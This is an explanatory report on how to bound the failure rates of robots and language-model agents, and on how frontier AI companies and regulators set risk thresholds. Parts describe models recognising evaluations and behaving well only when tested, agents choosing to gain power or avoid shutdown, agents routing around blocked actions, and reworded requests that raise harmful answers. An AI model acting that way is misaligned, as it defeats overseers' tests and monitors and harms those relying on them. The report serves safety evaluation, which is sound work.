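The 1% chance of a flawed model is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing zero, which is harder to defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities.

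An assessor can start from how often similar work turns out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues collected several such rates.

| Kind of work | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, if all journals got the scrutiny that top ones do | 0.1% to 1% retracted |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real-world use | About 88% |

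Many of these errors were probably minor, and none of the rates comes from robotics. A closer comparison is the stopping mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in six of seven earlier approaches. On this evidence, 1% looks optimistic for a complicated bound that nobody outside the company has checked.

The assessor can also report a range. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is between 0.1% and 5%, and the failure rate if it is wrong is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. With the company's calculated rate of 1 in a million, the total failure rate is between about 1.1 in a million and 5 in 10,000. Even this wide range may settle the decision, because all of it is below a limit of 1 in 1,000 and above a limit of 1 in a million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the decision depends on the uncertainty about the model, so the company should spend its money on reducing that uncertainty.

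A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the original example, this lowers the minimum possible total from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes didn't evaporate, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

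Independence matters here as much as it does for voting programs. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the lowest possible total is about one in a million instead of one in 10 million. A Markov model and a simulator built from the same list of hazards would both omit the glass door. A physical trial, or a hazard list from a separate team, is more likely to reveal it.

Finally, a company can limit its exposure by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe this policy, called "confidence bootstrapping". Suppose the first 5,000 missions in the original example pass without a failure. If the model were wrong and the failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of this record would be 0.7%. The probability that the model is wrong therefore falls from 1% to less than 0.01%, and the total risk per mission falls to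 about 1.1 in a million.

If the model is flawed, the failure rate might instead be lower and so harder to notice. After 5,000 clean missions, the worst case is a rate of about one in 5,000, which brings the total risk to about 1.7 in a million. That is still far below 1 in 100,000, the limit that no improvement inside the model could get below. Most of the reassurance comes from the assessor's initial 99% confidence in the model, since 5,000 clean missions on their own support a bound of only 0.06% at 95% confidence. A company that starts on quiet streets also has to gather new evidence before it expands downtown.

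## Bounding the failure rate of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads instructions in ordinary language and acts by running commands, calling other programs or controlling a robot. People can ask it for almost anything, and it may read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, so no engineer can list every possible input in a Markov model. Researchers have therefore adapted the earlier methods by replacing the environment model with something they can record or test.

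| Method | What stands in for the environment model |
|---|---|
| Model checking | Counts of what the agent did next in recorded runs |
| Repeated sampling | One fixed prompt, or a collection of prompts |
| Milestone tests | Prepared starting points partway through a task |
| Combining the risks of single steps | Measured error rates of the tools the agent uses |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration tasks, as with the KnowNo robots that ask for help |

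### A Markov chain learned from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether an agent is likely to break a safety rule. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. This process, called abstraction, turns each possible combination of answers into a state and leaves everything else about the kitchen out of the model.

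Software then builds a Markov chain by counting the moves between states in recorded runs. In the example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on next with an estimated probability of 31/184, or about 17%. The software also adds one imaginary observation to every move the expert considers possible, so that moves missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. If a state came up 100 times and has four possible successors, a move that never happened gets 1/104, or about 1%. That estimate comes from the added observations rather than the agent's behaviour, so it could be far from the true probability.

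While the agent works, the monitor uses PRISM's calculations to look up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tried both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

| What the monitor did | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
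|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warned below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stopped the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stopped the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stopped the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stopped the agent below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |

The warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. At least 38% of the runs with warnings ended safely but without completing the task.

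These results were measured on a benchmark. The paper's formal guarantee covers how closely the learned chain matches the agent. With enough recorded runs, the chain's probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, this required between 530 and 100,000 runs, because small errors in the estimates for single moves can add up to a large error in the final probability. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task because they were testing whether the monitor was useful with little data, not certifying it. Even with enough runs, a 10-point margin is too wide to support a bound of 1%.

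The guarantee also compares the learned chain with a "true" chain that has the same states, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover errors from badly chosen states. For example, if the expert chose no fact about towels, the robot is in the same state whether or not someone has left a tea towel on the hob that will catch fire when the stove is turned on. More runs only give a more precise average of the two situations. Language models may also violate the Markov assumption, since their next action can depend on anything earlier in the conversation, such as an instruction from twenty steps ago.

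The recorded runs must also represent the agent's real work. By default, the method samples inputs evenly, as the tests of Interfuser did, rather than in proportion to how often each occurs. The records also come from an agent without a monitor. An agent that receives a monitor's warnings behaves differently, so the chain describes it less well.

A second test, on the Apollo driving system, suggests that the chain's probabilities can be far from a usable bound. On drives where nothing went wrong, the monitor gave no false alarms with a threshold of 30%, but it gave them on 75% of drives with a threshold of 50% and on every drive with a threshold of 70%. The chain had therefore put the chance of a violation above 30% at some point in every safe drive. A monitor like this can still give useful early warnings, but its probabilities are too unreliable to quote as a failure rate.

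Blocking most unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest rating for certainty.

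### One prompt, many answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly 999 times and harmfully once. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated from repeated answers. Each experiment had a budget of 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When no answer was harmful, the upper limit was between 4% and 28%, which implies that the budget allowed between about 11 and 95 answers.

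The new part is the lower limit, which comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these can calculate the exact probability of a whole answer. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least the sum of the probabilities of all the different harmful answers found so far. This limit needs no confidence level, because it involves no sampling error. It can prove that a model fails a standard, but showing that a model meets one requires an upper limit. In one experiment the upper limit was 5%, more than 100,000 times the lower limit of about 4 in 10 million.

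Both limits apply to one prompt, one maximum answer length and one temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. In an example with a single prompt, repeated sampling produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The limits also depend on how answers are judged harmful. Several experiments used a short list of words, which would miss a harmful answer that used different ones. Nazeri and colleagues leave ranges of prompts to future work, and they tested models that answer questions, not agents that use tools.

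Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability that a model will give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A correct bound for the original wording would therefore have been useless to anyone worried about that request however it was worded.

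Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. The number of answers also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

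Sampling 10,000 answers for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and matched its results. But some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method can also miss kinds of harm that the altered version rarely produces.

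### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive billions from users, some of which will be more likely to produce a bad answer than any it tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much more likely. They measure the probability of a bad answer to each test prompt, even if no bad answer appears, and extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

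Suppose the highest probability of a bad answer is 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-6 among 1,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then get a bad answer about 0.04% of the time. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, on a scale where this pattern is a straight line.

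Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all the sizes they tested, the share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. To save computing time, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

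They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to gain power or avoid shutdown, depending on the instructions its developer had given it. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, although a model's choice between two options may differ from what it does as an agent.

Such forecasts help decide where to look, but they aren't risk bounds, because nobody has attached a confidence level to them and about a third were too low. The largest extrapolation in the study was also only by a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue to billions of prompts but could not afford to check.

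The combined risk from many low-risk prompts can also exceed the risk from the worst prompt. If a model receives 100 million prompts a day and each has a one in 10 million chance of a harmful answer, it will give about ten harmful answers a day, although no single prompt looks dangerous in a test. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of their reworded prompts and checked it against the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but they split the prompts at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts. Checking the forecast against requests that were not used to make it would have been a harder test.

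### Ten failures at each milestone

For some dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computers, testers need to bound how often the agent succeeds. A capable agent may still succeed so rarely that testers never see it happen. In the milestone method, testers divide the task into steps, start the agent from a prepared position at each step, and multiply the success rates. If the agent completes each of four steps 10% of the time, the estimate is one in 10,000. Testers would need about 100,000 full runs to see ten successes, but only about 400 short runs to see ten at every step.

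*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined the milestone method and another in which human experts guide the agent. Both give estimates that vary less than those from full runs. But the paper found that the milestone method underestimates the true success rate on many real-world tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive, and that the expert method underestimates it even more. If the task is dangerous, underestimating the agent's success rate understates the risk.

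Such an error can arise when an agent takes a shortcut. Suppose the agent in the example succeeds by bypassing all four steps in one run in 1,000. Its true success rate is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the estimate, and no test that starts at a milestone would reveal the difference.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what testers may conclude if an agent never succeeds at any milestone. Suppose it fails ten out of ten attempts at each of four milestones. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would have a 2.5% chance of producing this record, so testers can't rule out such an agent at 97.5% confidence. Its chance of passing all four in a row would be 0.088^4, or about 0.00006.

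Forty failures out of forty can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If it has to start again from the beginning, the record supports an upper limit of 1% on its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts, and with 100 attempts the agent in the example would finish about 98% of the time.

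A hidden common cause can also invalidate the bound. Suppose that in 1% of cases someone has left a password where the agent can find it, and that every attempt succeeds in those cases and fails in the rest. Tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes both milestones in 1 case in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance at each milestone is never higher in use than in the test. They state that the test can't check this assumption.

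### Adding up risks that may be related

Agents often rely on tools that make mistakes, such as a classifier that looks for confidential information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send two messages to an outside service. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that blocks only messages above 0.50 would let both through.

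If the two risks are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875,

or about 0.59. If the messages are never both confidential, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the second is confidential only when the first is too, it is 0.45. Without knowing how the risks are related, a monitor that wants a sound bound has to use 0.70.

The difference can be much larger when several things must go wrong together. Suppose a tool that removes confidential details fails on 10% of files, and the agent runs it twice on each file. A tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true failure rate may still be 10%, rather than the 1% you would get by assuming the two runs fail independently.

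Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method represents an agent's actions as a chain of logical rules and calculates an upper bound on the risk that holds however the tools' errors are related. It takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for typical agent tasks, so a monitor can run it before the agent acts. In tests on computer commands, it identified every case in which the worst possible risk was above the threshold. A calculation that used the highest plausible error rate for each tool but assumed the errors were independent missed between 4% and 17% of those cases. The researchers generated the error rates at random, so the tests checked the arithmetic but did not measure actual leaks.

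A bound that allows for any relationship between errors at different steps becomes less useful as tasks get longer. For an agent that takes 100 steps with a 1% risk of error at each, the worst-case failure rate is 100%, compared with 63% if the errors are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach. Knowing how errors are related would help tighten the bound, but it requires records of whole tasks, which are harder to collect than error rates for single tools.

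They also assume that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail. An engineer can test a classifier on thousands of ordinary documents and calculate a correct upper limit on its error rate, but that limit no longer holds if someone writes a document to get past the classifier.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the problem by when information becomes available. For a robot in a care home, one check covers whether the plan fits the caregiver's instructions and the rules, another covers whether the robot is certified for the conditions in the building, and a third monitors its movements. If each check holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, whether or not they are independent. The bound has only three terms, but someone still has to justify each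 99%. Bensalem and colleagues list several open problems, including how to estimate such probabilities from records whose steps depend on one another, and how to handle changes after release and agents that interact with other agents.

### When real use differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers do. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 0.1% of the time, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. A prompt that was one in a million during testing also stops being rare once somebody posts it online. An average over prompts doesn't protect against people who choose their inputs, so a bound has to hold for the worst prompt they can find. Ordinary users also change the mix of prompts, for example when they discover that an agent is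 good at something its developers never tested.

Benchmarks can also overstate how often agents act unsafely. Bensalem and colleagues cite one on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The benchmark's makers wrote its tasks to expose unsafe behaviour, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent acts unsafely in 40% of everyday tasks.

Retesting new versions is easier for software agents than for cars because many copies of an agent can run in parallel. A new model, a changed instruction or an extra tool counts as a new version. To support a bound of one failure in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one copy of the agent seven months, but 1,000 copies could finish in five hours, so the company can repeat the test for every release.

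Finding 30,000 realistic tasks and judging the results is harder. People can't read that many records, so another language model usually judges them. If this judge misses one failure in three, 30,000 runs that it marks as clean support a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues warn that judges make mistakes, and that a capable model might misbehave in ways a judge doesn't detect.

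Language models may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem that hardly arises with cars. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but testers can't assume that it will.

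Suppose an agent fails in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.1%. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, compared with 5% for an agent that behaves the same in tests and real tasks. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.1% more precise. If the testers knew that the agent recognised 90% of tests, they could multiply their bound by ten to get one that holds for real tasks. If it recognised all of them, no number of passed tests would support any bound on its failure rate in real tasks.

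Companies could measure this problem by comparing failure rates in tests with those in real use, much as Waymo's mileage can be compared with simulations. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues did so. Both groups drew their "deployment" prompts from the same collections as their test prompts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building systems that come with a bound on their failure rate, instead of measuring the rate after a system is finished. The approach needs a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

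ProbGuard has all of these parts on a small scale. Its Markov chain is the world model, "never reach an unsafe state" is the specification, and PRISM is the verifier. The main difficulty is that the world model can leave out a danger, as with the tea towel.

The specification can be wrong as well. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An engineer who doesn't notice a bad translation will get a valid proof of the wrong statement.

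Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that models of complicated things such as human biology are nowhere near complete enough for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the approach doesn't require a complete model of the world or absolute certainty, since a model can be limited to one use and can include its own uncertainty.

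The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Engineers can describe the memory of a computer program almost exactly, so a proof about it is very valuable. An agent that writes emails to strangers depends on how those strangers will react, and no comparable description of their reactions exists. The reply is convincing for systems that can be described almost exactly, but it does not answer the objection for general-purpose agents. Including uncertainty in the model helps only with possibilities the modeller has thought of, as with the delivery robot's interval model.

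Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. It chose bounded applications such as energy networks, which are a sensible place to start because network operators already measure what their networks do and can compare those measurements with the world model's predictions.

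## Setting frontier AI risk thresholds and judging claims to meet them

A company or regulator can use a bound to judge how large a risk could be. To decide whether to accept that risk, someone has to set a risk threshold, a stated level above which a system may not be built, released or used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set such thresholds and how AI companies could use them.

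### How to write a risk threshold

An AI company's risk threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the annual probability of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world by more than one in a million. This threshold specifies a harm, a probability, a period and the people at risk, and changing any of them makes it stricter or looser.

Regulators set risk limits over different periods. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, which is three in a million per year for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two thresholds like this. Between them, the operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly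 disproportionate to the benefit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may fit the business cycle, but a 12-month limit would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

A risk threshold can cover one person or a whole population. The US nuclear industry considers people within a mile of a plant for individual risk and everyone within 50 miles for risk to society. An AI company's customers can cause harm anywhere, so its threshold may need to cover the whole world.

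A risk threshold can cover a broad category of harm or a narrow one. US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If an AI company split biological risk into ten scenarios and stayed just under the same limit on each, it would be accepting a total risk of nearly ten times that limit.

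When AI adds to an existing danger, the threshold should usually cover only the increase. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The right baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. If each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing danger, they can all behave recklessly while each calls its own contribution small.

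Choosing the threshold is the hardest part. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from another industry or country, but existing thresholds vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable probabilities range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Maritime regulators set theirs by comparing risks with benefits, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model made it possible. Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number for AI, and regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set one.

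### Why companies use capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards or a halt. Companies prefer these thresholds because they can test what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate how much harm it will cause.

A model's risk depends on its abilities, how many people can use it, how many want to misuse it, and how well their targets are defended. The same model is more dangerous if 100 million people can use it than if only 50 vetted laboratories can. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict or inconsistent. For example, a company might unknowingly tolerate a much higher probability of disaster from hacking than from biology.

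Risk thresholds avoid this, because a company can apply the same limit on expected deaths to both. They also make it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. But a fixed limit gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, and a low estimate is easy to defend because there is so little data on catastrophic AI harms.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. It uses tests to find out when a model is close to that level.

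The EU's AI Act also uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations. This is an easy way to select models for closer scrutiny, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

### Policies and laws in December 2026

None of the four companies below publishes a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most rely on capability thresholds.

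Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and publishes reports on the overall risk from its own models.

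GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

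OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might meet this definition. Partly for that reason, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the definition.

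This is good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. But the finding was about what Astra could do with the right tools and access, not how likely anyone was to use it for a serious attack. OpenAI had already said in August that it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also describes critical levels of ability. When a model reaches one, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering, among other things, how well its safeguards work and what similar models are already available. It acknowledges that these assessments often involve some subjective analysis. It also reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. Every company could use this kind of comparison to call its own share of the risk small.

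xAI did have numerical limits, but they were for test scores. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 contains neither limit. The company now judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin whose size it doesn't give.

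The old limits were weak. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, someone who tries 14 wordings of a question has about an even chance of getting an answer, assuming each attempt is independent. A model could also lie in 49% of the MASK cases and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, called the limits near-meaningless. But MASK is a published test, so outsiders could at least check whether a model met that limit. xAI measured the other limit with an internal set of questions, so outsiders couldn't check it, and they can't check an unpublished judgement either.

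| Framework | What it uses as a threshold | Numbers it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Described abilities | For automated AI research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Described abilities | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Described abilities | None for acceptable risk |
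| xAI, December 2025 | Test scores | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK |
| xAI, June 2026 | The company's judgement, using risk tiers | None for acceptable risk |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to model the most serious risks (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and a Californian law. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but the tiers it publishes again describe abilities. So, at least on OpenAI's reading of the Code, a company can comply without publishing a probability.

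The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It gives no number for how probable such harm must be to count as material.

Three major AI proposals were pending in the US Congress on December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The regulator would probably have to decide how dangerous a model must be before it is blocked.

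### Building a risk estimate

To compare a model with a risk threshold, a company needs an estimate of harm. Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score is an input to this estimate, not the result. They describe an estimate that combines a scenario, which traces the steps from the source of the danger to the harm, with a probability for each step.

Suppose a company wants to know how likely its model is to contribute to a power-grid attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Its experts might divide the scenario into five factors. The numbers here are invented.

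| Factor | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for such an attack each year | 10 |
| Share of groups that get past its safeguards | 10% |
| Share of those that break into a grid operator's network | 5% |
| Share of those that manage to cut off power | 10% |
| Share of those power cuts that kill 1,000 people or more | 2% |

Multiplying the five gives 0.0001, or one such attack in 10,000 years.

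Police or intelligence records can inform the first factor, and tests of the model can inform the second and third. For the rest, the company has to ask experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend a structured procedure that checks how well the experts' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the total towards a convenient answer.

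The calculation above assumes that a group's chance of success at one step doesn't depend on how it did at the others. A Bayesian network can drop that assumption. It is a diagram in which arrows show which factors affect which, with a table of probabilities for each factor. Suppose 10% of the groups are skilled. A skilled group gets past the safeguards 55% of the time and then breaks into the network 41% of the time, while the others manage only 5% and 1%. The averages over all groups are still 10% and 5%, as in the table. But the share of groups that manage both is

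0.1 × 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.023,

instead of 0.005. The same skilled groups tend to succeed at both steps, which raises the estimated risk to about 1 in 2,200 per year.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for setting limits on cyber risk, with phishing as their example. They consider how AI makes messages more convincing, tailors them to each victim, automates the sending and helps defenders, then turn these effects into variables that researchers can measure. When new evidence arrives, such as a better estimate of how many people click on AI-written messages, the network updates the other probabilities. They offer this as a method and don't propose a single definitive threshold.

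### How far off the estimate could be

Suppose each of the five factors in the power-grid example could be three times too high or too low. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

The true risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41 per year.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so five equal errors together are √5 times as large as one. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of up to 3^√5, or about 12, which gives a range from about 1 in 117,000 to 1 in 860. An analyst can also get this range by simulation, drawing each factor at random from its range and multiplying the draws, many thousands of times.

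The simulation also gives an average risk, which is higher than the best estimate because doubling a factor adds more risk than halving it removes. If each factor has a 90% chance of being within its range and the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the average is about three times the best estimate, or 1 in 3,300.

So it matters a great deal whether experts err independently, and some evidence suggests that they don't. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Skilled general forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about progress, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of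 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

That forecast was wrong by a factor of about three, like the factors in the example. But it was wrong by a factor of 11 when measured by the share of problems that models still couldn't solve, which was 6% instead of 68%. The same mistake can therefore be small or large, depending on whether a risk model uses the success rate of attacks or the failure rate of defences.

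These forecasts concerned test scores, revenue and similar quantities, so they are not direct evidence of how well experts estimate the number of attackers or the deaths from a power cut. But several factors in a cyber-risk model depend on how capable AI becomes. If the experts all underestimate progress, they will underestimate all of those factors, and the total error will be closer to 243 than if their errors were independent. Company leaders forecast progress more accurately, but they also have the strongest interest in a low estimate of risk.

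### What the record of robots and cars implies

The failures of robots and driverless cars suggest four things to require before accepting a claim that an AI model meets a risk threshold.

The first is a stated environment model. Interfuser's failure rate in CARLA depended on how often the testers simulated fog, and a cyber-risk estimate similarly depends on who the attackers are and what they can do, which can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A January estimate that assumed people would have to do most of the work would have been out of date within the year. The company should therefore state which model version, tools, users and safeguards the estimate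 covers. It should also state what it assumes about attackers and about whether the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

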